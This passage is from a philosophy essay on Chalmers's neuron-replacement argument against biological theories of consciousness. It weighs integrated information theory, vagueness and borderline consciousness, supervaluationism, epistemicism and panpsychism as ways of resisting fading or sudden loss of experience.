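Some scientists defend a law under which a tiny physical change can make an abrupt difference to consciousness. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Tononi measures this with a quantity called Φ. Under the theory, only the system with the highest Φ among those that overlap is conscious, and Tononi calls this system a complex.

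Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the theory to the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. They predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, at some moment a minimal change in the traffic between the hemispheres would suddenly split one experience into two, belonging to two separate minds. Surgeons have cut the bundle in some patients with severe epilepsy, and Tononi and Koch think these patients have two minds.

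Suppose, for example, that Φ for each hemisphere stays at 7 as we weaken the callosum, while Φ for the whole brain falls evenly from 10 to 0.

| Strength of connection | Φ of whole brain | Φ of each hemisphere | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 7 | The whole brain |
| 80% | 8 | 7 | The whole brain |
| 71% | 7.1 | 7 | The whole brain |
| 69% | 6.9 | 7 | Each hemisphere |
| 0% | 0 | 7 | Each hemisphere |

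The highest Φ passes abruptly from one system to another, although no value of Φ jumps. Even the highest value falls smoothly to 7 and then stays there. The result of comparing two continuous magnitudes can change abruptly in this way without any infinite process. Chalmers's remark about compounding doesn't cover such comparisons, because he is considering how one magnitude depends on another, not which of two is greater.

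The theory also needs no separate constant to set where the change occurs, since the location follows from the values of Φ. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) presents this as a strength of the theory. It derives the account from five essential properties of experience and uses it to explain several facts besides the split brain. One is that consciousness doesn't depend on the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the system that supports consciousness but consists of largely independent zones. Another is that we lose consciousness in dreamless sleep although the cortex remains active. An opponent who adopted the theory would therefore have independent reasons for her abrupt change, whereas Sebastián and Martínez's equation provides none.

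When the brain splits, rich experience continues on both sides. Reversing the example gives something closer to sudden loss. As the connection strengthens past 70 per cent, each hemisphere goes from having its own rich experience to having none, because the whole brain becomes the conscious system. The theory thus allows a minimal change to end a system's experience without any fading, although another experience begins at the same moment.

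Weakening the callosum alters the signals that pass between neurons, so the systems before and after the change aren't functional isomorphs. The replacement series preserves those signals and how each part would respond to different ones. Those responses matter because Tononi and Koch hold that even silent neurons can contribute to experience. If Φ depended only on relations between whole neurons, every system in the series would have the same Φ and Robot would be conscious.

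But the theory also compares descriptions of a system at different levels of detail, and a chip's internal parts may interact quite differently from a neuron's. Replacing one more neuron could therefore change which system, at which level of detail, has the highest Φ, and so end the experience of the brain as a whole without changing behaviour. Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, so we can't say whether this would happen in Chalmers's series. Chalmers could also object that the theory still contains a brute discontinuity, because only the system with the highest Φ is conscious and a competing system with a slightly lower Φ has no experience at all.

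## Whether the point of loss is vague

Chalmers's argument assumes that every system in the replacement series is either conscious or not, so there must be a last conscious system, followed by one with no experience. But many ordinary words have no exact boundary. A man losing his hair is, for a while, neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. If "conscious" is vague in the same way, the series may contain borderline cases, and an opponent might avoid both fading and sudden loss by saying that experience ends somewhere among them.

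"Vagueness" here has its usual philosophical meaning, which is whatever produces the sorites paradox. In everyday speech, a vague answer is often just an unspecific one, such as "he is in some bar", as Eklund (2013) points out in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*.

### The heap and the brain

The paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. If we start with a million grains of sand and apply the premise about taking away one grain 999,999 times, we have to call a single grain a heap. The replacement series allows an argument of the same form, with the tolerance principle as its second premise:

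1. The intact person is conscious.
2. Replacing one neuron never turns a conscious system into one that isn't conscious.
3. So Robot is conscious.

This argument is much shorter than Chalmers's and needs no claims about Joe or the laws of nature. But if one neuron is too small a part of the brain for its replacement to end consciousness, it also seems too small for its removal to do so. The same reasoning would then lead to the false conclusion that a person is still conscious after a hundred billion removals, with no neurons left.

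The tolerance principle also works in reverse. If one replacement never ends consciousness, then a system one replacement away from an unconscious one must also be unconscious. Someone sure that Robot had no experience could reason back along the series and conclude that the intact person had none either. The principle implies only that either both ends of the series are conscious or neither is.

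Smaller steps make the principle more tempting. Suppose we know that exactly one step in a series ends consciousness, but have no idea which. In a series of ten steps, any given step has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless. With a thousand steps the chance is 99.9 per cent, and with a billion, 99.9999999 per cent. We could be almost certain that any step we picked was harmless, just as someone with one lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing. But the claim that every step is harmless is still false in all three series, because smaller steps are also more numerous.

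Even if nobody would notice a difference at any step, some steps could still change the experience. Chalmers makes a similar point about colour in *The Conscious Mind*. A small enough change in a shade of red goes unnoticed, but some of these changes must alter the experience, because otherwise a thousand of them could turn red into blue without changing how the colour looks.

### Does Chalmers rely on the tolerance principle?

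Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites, because he rules out only large transitions, from rich experience to none. He says sorites arguments usually depend on mistaking a continuum for a dichotomy, as when we overlook the many vague cases between heaps and non-heaps. He accepts that there might be a continuum between the person and Robot, and uses the case of Joe to argue separately that the systems in the middle are impossible. He adds in a note that there are genuine sorites arguments "in the ballpark", and cites one by Tienson (1987).

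He is right about the form of his argument, but his reasons for rejecting sudden loss may still get some of their appeal from the tolerance principle. We can test this by applying them to a case where experience has already faded to a trace of grey. The objection about discontinuous laws becomes much weaker, because there is little experience left to lose. The objection about switching also weakens, because a trace of grey that comes and goes is less bizarre than the experience of a whole basketball game that does. But the objection about arbitrariness is as strong as before, because it would be just as arbitrary for the last trace to vanish with 25 per cent of the neurons left as for a rich experience to vanish there. This objection comes closest to the tolerance principle, since it applies to any exact boundary, however large or small the loss.

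Chalmers uses it in that general way later in the book, when he asks whether systems as simple as thermostats might have experience. His remark that it would be odd for one extra element to make a system conscious comes from this discussion. He adds that any specific point at which experience appeared would seem arbitrary, and that we don't have to choose one if even very simple systems have experience.

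Chalmers offers the remark about one extra element only as one consideration in favour of a view he calls speculative. If it were a strict rule, it would exclude a fade to nothing as well as sudden loss, and he would not have needed the case of Joe. His argument about replacement does not need the remark, provided that the argument relies on the size of the loss and not on the oddness of there being any boundary.

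In the same passage, he considers whether the boundary could be vague. He says we needn't decide exactly when someone becomes bald, but he finds it much less plausible that it could be indeterminate whether a system is conscious.

### A third possibility

Mogensen thinks it could be indeterminate. The continuum that Chalmers accepts consists of weaker and weaker experiences, each of them definitely present. In Mogensen's alternative the experience never gets weaker, but it becomes less and less definite that the system has it:

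| Part of the series | The original vivid experience | Any other experience | Any experience at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Definitely present | Definitely absent | Definitely present |
| Middle | Indeterminate | Definitely absent | Indeterminate |
| Late | Definitely absent | Definitely absent | Definitely absent |

On this view, no system definitely sees tepid pink while describing bright red. Joe either sees the uniforms as vividly as the original person does or sees nothing, and it is indeterminate which. If he is conscious, he is right about his experience, and if he isn't, his case is no worse than Robot's. So no system in the series is definitely conscious and badly mistaken about its experience.

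Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious, and he would then be wrong. This does not trouble Mogensen, because anyone who rejects organizational invariance already accepts that Robot makes the same mistake. Chalmers's claim that conscious beings generally judge their experience correctly generalizes from known cases, which include no uncontroversial borderline cases of consciousness. We therefore have no evidence that a borderline system would recognize its own condition.

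Mogensen relies on two assumptions, and he calls both controversial. The first is that consciousness has vague boundaries. He considers a biological theory on which experience is a pattern of brain activity, much as water is the liquid form of H₂O. What counts as brain activity is surely vague, because no exact proportion of the active matter has to be neural. On this theory, the boundary of experience is therefore vague too.

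The second assumption is that an experience is a single pattern spanning much of the brain. Mogensen cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who describes a "coherent brain-scale assembly" that binds many groups of neurons. Dehaene, however, sees no reason why a simulation of this architecture couldn't be conscious. The overall pattern is the same in every system in the series, and only its material changes. So if a system in the middle has any conscious pattern of brain activity, that pattern must be the original one.

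Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping the statue's shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but it is never indeterminate whether a bronze of some other philosopher does.

The comparison with a bronze statue works well if experience is identical with brain activity, but less well if experience is something further that brain activity produces according to a basic law. Once we know how much of the statue is bronze, the only open question is whether to call it "a bronze". A basic law linking brain activity to experience would have to settle what happens in every mixture of neurons and chips, however we used the word "brain". Chalmers gives a related reason for doubting that consciousness can be indeterminate. We can explain a borderline case of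 baldness by counting hairs, but if experience is not reducible to anything more basic, we have nothing comparable to count to explain a borderline case of consciousness.

Mogensen thinks that assuming consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against biological theories. His objection is fair if the theory identifies experience with brain activity. An opponent who thinks that living tissue produces experience by a further law can't use his reply so easily. Chalmers meant his argument to work whether or not experience is something over and above the physical, but whether vagueness is a good reply to it seems to depend on which of these is true.

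### Acceptable cut-offs

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, lets us state Mogensen's proposal more exactly. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Imagine a series of ten cases, from the intact person in case 1 to Robot in case 10. Suppose we can make "conscious" precise by choosing a cut-off, the last case that counts as conscious, and that any cut-off from 4 to 7 is acceptable. If we weight the four cut-offs equally, we can measure how close to true it is that a system is conscious by the share of cut-offs on which it counts as conscious. Mogensen uses degrees of truth of this kind.

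| Case | Cut-off 4 | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 6 | Cut-off 7 | Degree of truth of "it is conscious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| 7 | No | No | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| 8 to 10 | No | No | No | No | 0 |

The first four cases are definitely conscious, cases 5, 6 and 7 are borderline, and the last three are definitely not conscious. The cut-off can therefore be drawn after case 4, 5, 6 or 7. The sentence "case 5 is the last conscious case" isn't true, because it is true on only one of these four cut-offs rather than all of them. The same goes for cases 4, 6 and 7, and for every other case the sentence is false on all four. So no sentence that names the point of loss is true, but "there is a last conscious case" is true because there is one on every cut-off.

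This also explains why the tolerance principle is tempting. The principle is false on every cut-off, because each one places the end of consciousness at a single step. But no particular step is a definite exception. For example, "If case 5 is conscious, so is case 6" fails only on cut-off 5 and holds on the other three. Because we find nothing definitely wrong with any step we examine, we mistakenly accept the general principle.

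It is awkward for Mogensen that the sentence "there is a last conscious case" is true. On his view, every system has either the original vivid experience of the basketball game or no experience at all. So wherever the cut-off is drawn, the last conscious case has the full experience and the next has none. It is therefore true that some replacement takes a system from rich experience to no experience. This contradicts step 9 of the nine-step version of Chalmers's argument, which says that no single small replacement can do that.

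A supervaluationist accepts step 4, the claim that every case is either conscious or not conscious, because it is true on every cut-off, even for case 6. They reject only the stronger claim that every case is *definitely* conscious or *definitely* not, which the proof that there is a critical step doesn't need. Supervaluationism therefore leaves steps 4 and 5 in place, and the opponent has to give up step 9.

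Mogensen acknowledges this commitment in a note. He says there is no sudden loss in the sense that it is not true of any particular pair of neighbouring cases that the first has experience and the second does not. His example of the ever fainter pencilled sentence is meant to show that sudden loss would be harmless anyway.

Whether the commitment matters depends on why it is true. However we make "bald" precise, one hair must make the difference between being bald and not being bald, but nobody concludes that nature contains a jump at some hair. "There is a last man who isn't bald" is true because of how we would draw the line, not because of anything special about the last man. If experience just is brain activity, the same can be said of the critical step, and Chalmers's objections about discontinuous laws and arbitrary points no longer apply. It is still hard to accept that whether someone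 has a throbbing headache could depend on where we draw a line.

### Dividing the borderline stretch

The earlier case against sudden loss got stronger as we divided each replacement into smaller ones, because a whole field of experience then had to depend on a few molecules. Degrees of truth, by contrast, change less at each step as the steps get smaller. In the ten-case series, replacing one part lowers the degree to which it is true that a system is conscious by at most 0.25. If we divide each replacement into a thousand equal steps and allow a cut-off at every new case from 4 to 7, that stretch has 3,000 steps and 3,001 acceptable cut-offs, so each step lowers the degree of truth by much less.

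| Division of each replacement | Acceptable cut-offs | Largest fall in degree of truth at one step | Experience lost at the critical step, on any one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.25 | All of it |
| 1,000 steps | 3,001 | About 0.00033 | All of it |
| 1,000,000 steps | 3,000,001 | About 0.00000033 | All of it |

The third column resembles a gradual fade and the fourth a jump, so Mogensen can say that consciousness degrades gradually in one sense, although no system definitely has a degraded experience.

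Dividing the replacement into smaller steps therefore helps him in one way. The claim that replacing a particular molecule ended the person's experience gets closer to false as the steps get smaller. But the claim that replacing some molecule or other ended the whole experience stays true at every scale. Someone who finds this second claim absurd will not be reassured by being told that no particular molecule makes it true.

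The table also leaves an exact boundary between the last definitely conscious case and the first borderline one. Supervaluationists can reply that the range of acceptable cut-offs is itself vague and might begin a little before or after case 4. Either way, the difference at that boundary is tiny when the steps are small, because the first borderline system is conscious on all but one of the acceptable cut-offs.

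Another theory of degrees avoids the awkward true sentence. It treats "A and B" as only as true as its less true part, and a "there is" sentence as only as true as its truest example. In the ten-case series, the two parts of "case 6 is conscious and case 7 is not" are true to degrees 0.5 and 0.75, so the whole sentence is true to degree 0.5. No other pair of neighbours gives a higher degree, so "Some replacement ends consciousness" is only half true.

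The drawback is that some logical truths become half true as well. "Case 6 is either conscious or not conscious" is true to degree 0.5, and so is the contradiction "case 6 is both conscious and not conscious". An opponent who wants to avoid even an unlocated point of loss may have to give up ordinary logic.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

Mogensen's reply also has to work if we replace the visual neurons first. For part of that process, it may be indeterminate whether the person sees anything. But once we have replaced the last visual neuron, a biological theorist might expect sight to be definitely absent and the other experiences to remain, so vagueness would only postpone the problem.

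Mogensen agrees that he needs neural holism to avoid this result. On that view, a person's experience depends on whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. If it does, she has the entire original experience, including sight, and if it doesn't, she has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether she has any part of the experience.

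So on a biological theory, if most of the brain is still alive, the whole pattern might definitely count as brain activity even when every visual neuron is silicon. The person would then definitely see the uniforms, although no living tissue encodes what she sees. If we instead replaced everything except the visual neurons, she might have no visual experience even though those neurons were all alive and firing normally.

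One objection is that people who lose the visual cortex to brain damage can lose sight but keep their other experiences. Mogensen replies that in these people the overarching pattern no longer contains visual information, whereas after the replacement it still does. A brain's organization would then determine what a conscious person experiences, and its material would help determine whether she experiences anything. This view is consistent, but it gives living tissue a narrower role than many biological theorists might have expected.

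The living neurons that encode sound, smell and pain are still connected to one another, and they might seem to form a smaller brain-wide pattern of their own. It is harder to explain why that pattern wouldn't produce an experience with everything except sight. Mogensen has to answer that it can't produce an experience of its own while it belongs to a larger assembly of neurons and silicon. He therefore needs something like the rule in integrated information theory that a system can't be conscious if it overlaps with another that has a higher Φ, and he needs the larger, mixed assembly to take precedence.

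His argument for neural holism starts from phenomenal holism, the view that a person's total experience at a time is basic, and that each part of it, such as a pain or a patch of colour, is conscious only because it belongs to some total experience. If total experiences are brain-wide patterns, and the parts of an experience are parts of its pattern, neural holism follows. One reason to accept phenomenal holism is that it would explain why everything a person experiences at a given moment belongs to a single overall experience. The philosopher Tim Bayne has defended the view, and Chalmers has too, with some qualifications. Chalmers therefore can't easily dismiss this part of the reply, although he would reject identifying experiences with patterns of brain activity.

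The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself, which is one reason to reject holism. Replacing the visual neurons would then presumably remove only visual experience. But Mogensen points out that this activity may not be available for a person to report or think about. If Lamme is right, healthy people may have experiences they can't judge correctly, and Chalmers has less reason to rule out Joe.

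Mogensen therefore offers Chalmers a choice between holism, which protects the appeal to vagueness, and a local theory, which weakens the case against fading. He admits that Chalmers may be able to avoid both, because Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory. The choice is also less relevant to Joe than it seems, because Lamme's theory might allow a person to miss some of what she sees, whereas Joe is wrong about almost everything he experiences, including a headache he is attending to.

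### Borderline consciousness outside the series

This assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there probably are some, without appealing to the replacement series. He distinguishes them from experiences with unclear content. Someone who imagines a speckled hen without imagining a definite number of speckles is definitely having an experience, whereas in a borderline case it isn't definite that there is any experience at all.

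He lays out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious systems and the rest, or some systems are borderline. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive, which leaves a choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. He adds that even people who accept one of the first two usually face a similar choice about a closely related property.

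Schwitzgebel draws on scientific theories of consciousness to argue against a sharp line. According to global workspace theories, a state is conscious when its information is widely available across the brain. In other theories, consciousness depends on flexible learning or on how a system represents itself. All of these features come in degrees, among animals and during a person's development, and none of the theories gives a reason to expect an exact threshold.

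Someone might reply that consciousness arrives suddenly, as ice does when water freezes. Schwitzgebel answers that many of water's properties change together when it freezes. Falling asleep and going under anaesthesia don't always involve such a broad change at the boundary of consciousness. If consciousness can change dramatically while little else does, it becomes detached from its physical basis and from our evidence for it, and seems to have little effect on what we do.

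The other possibility is that consciousness begins sharply but in a tiny amount. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to say which animal would have so little. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The difficulty is even greater in the replacement series, where a system near the end of a fade would have human vision, hearing and memory but only a tiny amount of experience.

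These arguments support borderline cases in general more than they support them in the replacement series. Workspace size and the capacities for learning and self-representation vary between a snail and a person, but they are the same in the original person, Joe and Robot, who differ only in material. If consciousness depends on one of these functional features, every system in the series has as much of that feature as the original person, and Joe is definitely conscious. Schwitzgebel's case helps Mogensen mainly by showing that a vague boundary would not be unusual. Anyone who thinks the boundary runs through the series still needs a separate reason.

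### Whether we can imagine a borderline case

Many people find borderline consciousness impossible to imagine. We can imagine that a snail feels something, or that it feels nothing, but half-feeling something still seems to be feeling something. Some philosophers argue from this that consciousness can't have borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel accepts that the intuition is strong but thinks it rests on an impossible demand. To imagine a borderline case in the way we want, we would have to imagine what it is like to be in that state. But if the state is borderline, there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in it. Whatever we manage to imagine from the inside will be a definite experience, so it won't be a borderline case. He compares this to looking for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald.

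He also compares it to a student's first encounter with imaginary numbers. The student complains that she can't count 3i sheep, where i is the square root of −1. She is right, but counting sheep is the wrong test, and mathematicians can use imaginary numbers without contradiction. Similarly, if we had the correct theory of consciousness, we might be able to describe borderline cases from the outside. If a workspace of size X were definitely conscious and one of size X − 1,000 definitely not, we could point to those of size X − 360 and X − 742 and study how they worked.

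This is a good answer to the complaint, because we would expect to be unable to imagine a borderline state from the inside. It doesn't show that such states exist, since we would also be unable to imagine them if they were impossible. Schwitzgebel rests his positive case on the graded basis of consciousness and on the problems with the alternatives.

The difficulty leads Everett (1996), in *Qualia and vagueness*, to deny that we experience qualia at all. He argues that qualia would have to be essentially vague and that nothing essentially vague can exist. He thinks the usual replies to the sorites paradox fail here because they need a distinction between a determinate reality and how it appears to us. A pile of sand has an exact number of grains whatever it looks like, but it is harder to separate the facts about a headache from how it seems. A biological theorist would say that there are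 determinate facts about neurons and chips, but she has to identify the headache with some of them before she can use the usual replies.

### Whether Robot is a borderline case

The borderline cases so far have all been in the middle of the series. The philosopher David Papineau suggests another kind of indeterminacy, which could extend to Robot himself. As Schwitzgebel explains, Papineau thinks that "conscious" may not refer to exactly one property. In ordinary people, a certain neural state and a certain functional state always occur together, and our use of the word doesn't settle which of them it refers to.

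Papineau compares the word "conscious" to a word for whale oil among people who later start using a petroleum product that looks and works the same way. Their word applies to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it referred to a chemical or biological type. There may be no fact about which it referred to. In the same way, a silicon double of a person would count as conscious if "conscious" referred to the functional state, but not if it referred to the neural one.

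We can add this to the ten-case series as a fifth acceptable way of making "conscious" precise, on which all ten cases are conscious. The sentence "There is a last conscious case followed by an unconscious one" is then true on only four of the five ways, so it no longer counts as true. Papineau's kind of indeterminacy therefore avoids, with the same logic, the commitment to a point of loss that Mogensen's kind keeps.

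But then the opponent can no longer defend the original claim that Robot is unconscious, only that he is unconscious in one acceptable sense of the word. Schwitzgebel sees little room for this kind of indeterminacy. He thinks that seeing, feeling pain and having a vivid thought share an obvious property, and that "conscious" refers to that property even if we don't know what it depends on.

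## Accepting an exact point of loss

Some philosophers deny that consciousness can be borderline. If they also think that Robot is unconscious, they have to accept an exact critical step. If that step is divided finely enough, they must also accept that replacing a single molecule ended the person's experience. Other philosophers think that "conscious" is a vague word but that even vague words have exact boundaries, so they are committed to a critical molecule too.

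### Arguments against borderline consciousness

People often compare consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is definitely on if it shines at all. The comparison illustrates an intuition but is not an argument for it. Mogensen says there are few explicit arguments for this intuition, and he cites one by Michael Antony and one by Jonathan Simon.

Antony presents his in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). Following the reconstruction by Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, we can set out its main line like this:

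1. We can conceive of a borderline case of something only if we can think of the clear cases, the borderline cases and the clear non-cases as sharing certain properties. These properties must come from our ordinary idea of the thing.
2. Every property in our ordinary idea of a conscious state either implies consciousness or doesn't.
3. Unconscious states lack any property that implies consciousness, so the three groups can't share one of those.
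4. Our ordinary idea of a conscious state contains no other property that would do.
5. So we can't conceive of a borderline conscious state, and our concept of a conscious state is sharp.

Baldness passes the test in step 1. Bald men, borderline men and men with full heads of hair all have heads and some quantity of hair, and only the quantity varies along the series. For conscious states, the obvious candidates for what varies are subjectivity and qualia, but both imply consciousness. Brain activity doesn't imply it, but Antony says that brain activity isn't part of our ordinary idea of a conscious state, because materialists and their opponents start from the same idea when they argue about whether the mind is physical. Duration and intensity don't help either, since even a brief, faint experience is definitely conscious.

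Chin rejects step 4. A dualist who thinks experience is something beyond the physical can still believe that conscious and unconscious states both involve neurons, so we can include neural properties without taking sides on dualism. Chin thinks we already classify animals by how closely their behaviour and nervous systems resemble ours, and that this is why octopuses strike us as borderline.

This reply shows that we can order systems by some physical property, but not that the ones in the middle are borderline conscious. Each might be definitely conscious or definitely not, even if we can't tell which. Simon's argument starts from this point. He thinks that every borderline case has some description that reveals it as one. For example, a competent English speaker who is told that a man is five foot ten can see why he is a borderline case of "tall". But however fully we describe a brain with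 half its neurons replaced, we can coherently imagine that it has no experience at all, so the description can't reveal a borderline case of consciousness. Simon concludes that "conscious" isn't vague, provided that we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person with no experience.

Mogensen thinks both arguments face serious challenges from Geoffrey Hall (2023). Papineau describes Hall's idea in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. If consciousness is vague, the vagueness may carry over to our grasp of it and prevent us from definitely knowing about any borderline case. Papineau's example uses Thomas Nagel's view that we imagine a conscious state from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If the state is borderline, our imagining will be borderline too, so we never definitely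 succeed in imagining it.

If this is right, there could be borderline cases that no description would reveal to us, and Simon's requirement is too strict. Antony's argument also becomes weaker, since we might be unable to conceive of a borderline state because it is borderline.

Papineau suspects that we find it intuitive that nothing can be borderline conscious because we still half believe that consciousness is some extra non-physical stuff. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought that life required a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked. We now call viruses borderline cases without much discomfort. Tye answers that giving up the vital force was easy, whereas a similar change in our idea of consciousness would imply that experience never existed. Papineau thinks this assumes what Tye needs to show,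 since we might only have been wrong about what experience is.

Even if consciousness ends at an exact point, the amount of experience lost there depends on how much has already faded. Replacing the critical molecule could remove only the last trace of experience or the entire experience of a basketball game.

### A cut-off, or consciousness everywhere

Sharpness is hard to reconcile with most theories of what consciousness depends on. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then the common versions of several familiar theories are false. These include theories that identify consciousness with complex physical or functional properties, and dualist theories that link it to such properties by law. The conflict arises, as Chin explains, because the relevant neural and functional concepts are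 usually vague. Antony's conclusion is therefore a problem for Chalmers as well as the biological theorist, since it is vague how much of a functional organization a damaged brain can lose before it no longer has that organization.

Evolution raises the same problem on a larger scale. Mogensen points out that human beings evolved from the first single-celled organisms through billions of years of small changes. He finds it incredible that an exact boundary separates the conscious organisms from the rest. Someone who agrees with him but denies that there are borderline cases must take one of two extreme positions. She must either say that nothing is conscious or accept panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present even in the basic constituents of matter.

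Tye takes the second option. He thinks that particles such as electrons have a simple form of consciousness with no content, which he calls "consciousness*". It passes from the particles to a larger system only when the system has representational states that are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. A person has such states, but a rock or a tree doesn't. Tye compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant, which can be elegant as a whole only if the acts fit together in the right way.

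Papineau objects in his review that Tye's theory still has an arbitrary boundary. Tye admits that it can be vague whether the parts of a system are arranged into poised representations. But he thinks it can't be vague whether consciousness* has passed to the whole system, so it must begin to pass at some exact point along a vague range. If an exact point is unacceptably arbitrary for other theories, it should be for Tye's as well.

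*TAMING of the abrupt emergence* (2026) is a later defence of a panpsychist idea. It also starts from the worry that consciousness would otherwise have emerged abruptly, but it defends only the continuity of mind through evolution.

A panpsychist can accept the tolerance principle without absurdity, if the principle concerns only whether a system contains any consciousness. Most people find it absurd that a person could lose neuron after neuron and never reach a point where consciousness is gone. But a panpsychist can say that some consciousness remains as long as a single particle does.

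But this doesn't help Chalmers's opponent, who wants to know when the person's headache ends. The particles in a chip are conscious* too, and Robot's states guide his actions just as the original person's do. So on Tye's view Robot seems to be conscious, and no molecule in the series makes any difference. Another panpsychist might hold that only living tissue can combine simple consciousness into a person's experience. She would still need a critical molecule whose replacement ended the experience of the game, though not all the consciousness in the system. Saying that the molecule had some tiny experience of its own wouldn't explain why replacing it had this effect.

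### Boundaries we cannot know

Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994), holds that every vague word has an exact boundary, and that we call a case borderline because we can't know which side it falls on. In the ten-case series, a supervaluationist counts four cut-offs as equally acceptable, while an epistemicist thinks that exactly one of them is correct.

The main argument for epistemicism is that it lets us keep ordinary logic. If a million grains make a heap, one grain doesn't, and every pile in between either is a heap or isn't, then removing some particular grain turns a heap into something else. Epistemicists say nobody has discovered which grain it is because a word's boundary depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated for us to trace, and because knowledge needs a margin for error.

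Suppose that the word "brain" applies to every system in the series with at most 43,207,518,660 of its neurons replaced, and that someone guesses this number. If a few English speakers had used the word a little differently, the boundary would have been one neuron further along. She would have made the same guess and been wrong, so her belief is true only by luck.

Mogensen shows how epistemicism leads to sudden loss. He supposes, as in his reply from vagueness, that the person's experience is identical with one overall pattern of brain activity and that no other experience ever takes its place. If epistemicism is true, "brain activity" has an exact boundary, so some system in the series has the pattern and the next one doesn't. The earlier system therefore has the full experience of the basketball game, and the later one has none. If the replacements are small enough, the two systems differ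 by one molecule.

Mogensen doesn't think an exact point of loss is a problem for epistemicists. They already believe that one neuron can make the difference between a brain and something that isn't a brain. If brain activity is necessary for consciousness, they should expect that neuron to make the difference to consciousness as well.

Epistemicism also helps reconcile sharpness with theories of the brain. Mogensen points out that, on this view, a vague expression could always have a precise counterpart that applies to exactly the same things, even if nobody could find it. "Conscious" might therefore be sharp, as Antony and Simon think, and still apply to exactly those systems with the right kind of brain activity.

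However, it is odd for an experience to end at a boundary that depends partly on how we use a word. People in a neighbouring country might speak a dialect that is the same as ours except that "brain" applies to one more system in the series. Whether that system has a headache surely can't depend on which dialect we are speaking.

The epistemicist might say that the meaning of "headache" shifts along with that of "brain", so it differs slightly between the two dialects. Then neither boundary marks anything important, and the end of a "headache" at the critical step is as trivial as the end of a "heap". That is very hard to believe about a pain. But if "headache" means the same in both dialects, the boundary of "brain" matches the point where headaches end in at most one of them. The match would be a coincidence, and we would still need to explain why headaches end there.

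### Bright socks in faint pencil

Mogensen offers his example of a sentence about Teru's bright yellow socks, written in ever fainter pencil, to readers who accept epistemicism and are embarrassed by sudden loss. The example distinguishes a vehicle, which carries content, from the content itself. The pencil marks are the vehicle, and what they convey about the socks is the content. For the person at the game, the vehicle is her experience and the content is what it represents. When she sees a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, her experience isn't itself yellow or triangular.

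The final loss is therefore a large change in what the person experiences, caused by a small change in the neural vehicle. The critical molecule would not need to have a special role. Replacing it would remove the last bit of neural matter that the vehicle needed, just as a slightly lighter touch of the pencil leaves no sentence on the page.

Mogensen also uses this distinction to explain why Joe wouldn't notice anything wrong. He draws on G. E. Moore's (1903) observation that when we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we find ourselves attending to the blue of the sky, and it is at least difficult to find anything else. If so, Joe could be badly wrong about his experience only by being wrong about its content. But he represents the same bright uniforms as the original person, so it is no surprise that he can't tell if only the vehicle has degraded.

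This defence would work against both of Chalmers's objections, because the vehicle fades without making Joe mistaken, and the content disappears suddenly without any large change in the vehicle. But whether it works depends on how closely the brain resembles the page.

In a closer analogy, we would replace the graphite in the pencilled sentence with ink, one grain at a time, keeping every stroke equally dark. When we finished, there would no longer be a *pencilled* sentence on the page, but the sentence would still be there, having stayed perfectly legible throughout, and it would still describe bright yellow socks.

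The replacement series resembles this version more than Mogensen's, because no signal in the brain gets weaker. A biological theorist has to say that experience is like the pencilled sentence, which stops existing when too much of it is in ink, while Chalmers can say that it is like the sentence itself, which can be written in anything. We can't determine from the analogy which of them is right.

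Content may not disappear from the series. Robot's chips respond to yellow jerseys and guide his cheering just as the person's neurons did. According to Papineau's review, Tye thinks that an internal state represents whatever it appropriately varies with, and on such a theory Robot still represents a yellow jersey. Mogensen allows in a note that an unconscious vehicle with similar content might arise as the conscious one ends. But then the system represents the jersey as bright yellow throughout and only stops doing so consciously. The faint handwriting example shows how content can vanish all at once when its vehicle does, but not how consciousness can vanish while the content remains.

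Another difficulty is that a sentence can lose its meaning in parts. If the word "brightly" became illegible before the rest, the sentence would still describe yellow socks, but not as bright. Whole pages fade even less neatly, with some lines lasting longer than others. Mogensen again needs neural holism to rule out a similar piecemeal loss in the brain.

As with vagueness, whether the analogy removes the brute discontinuity depends on how experience is related to the brain. If experience is identical with a pattern of brain activity, there is no law connecting the two that could contain a jump, and the only remaining difficulty is believing that a headache could end in this way.

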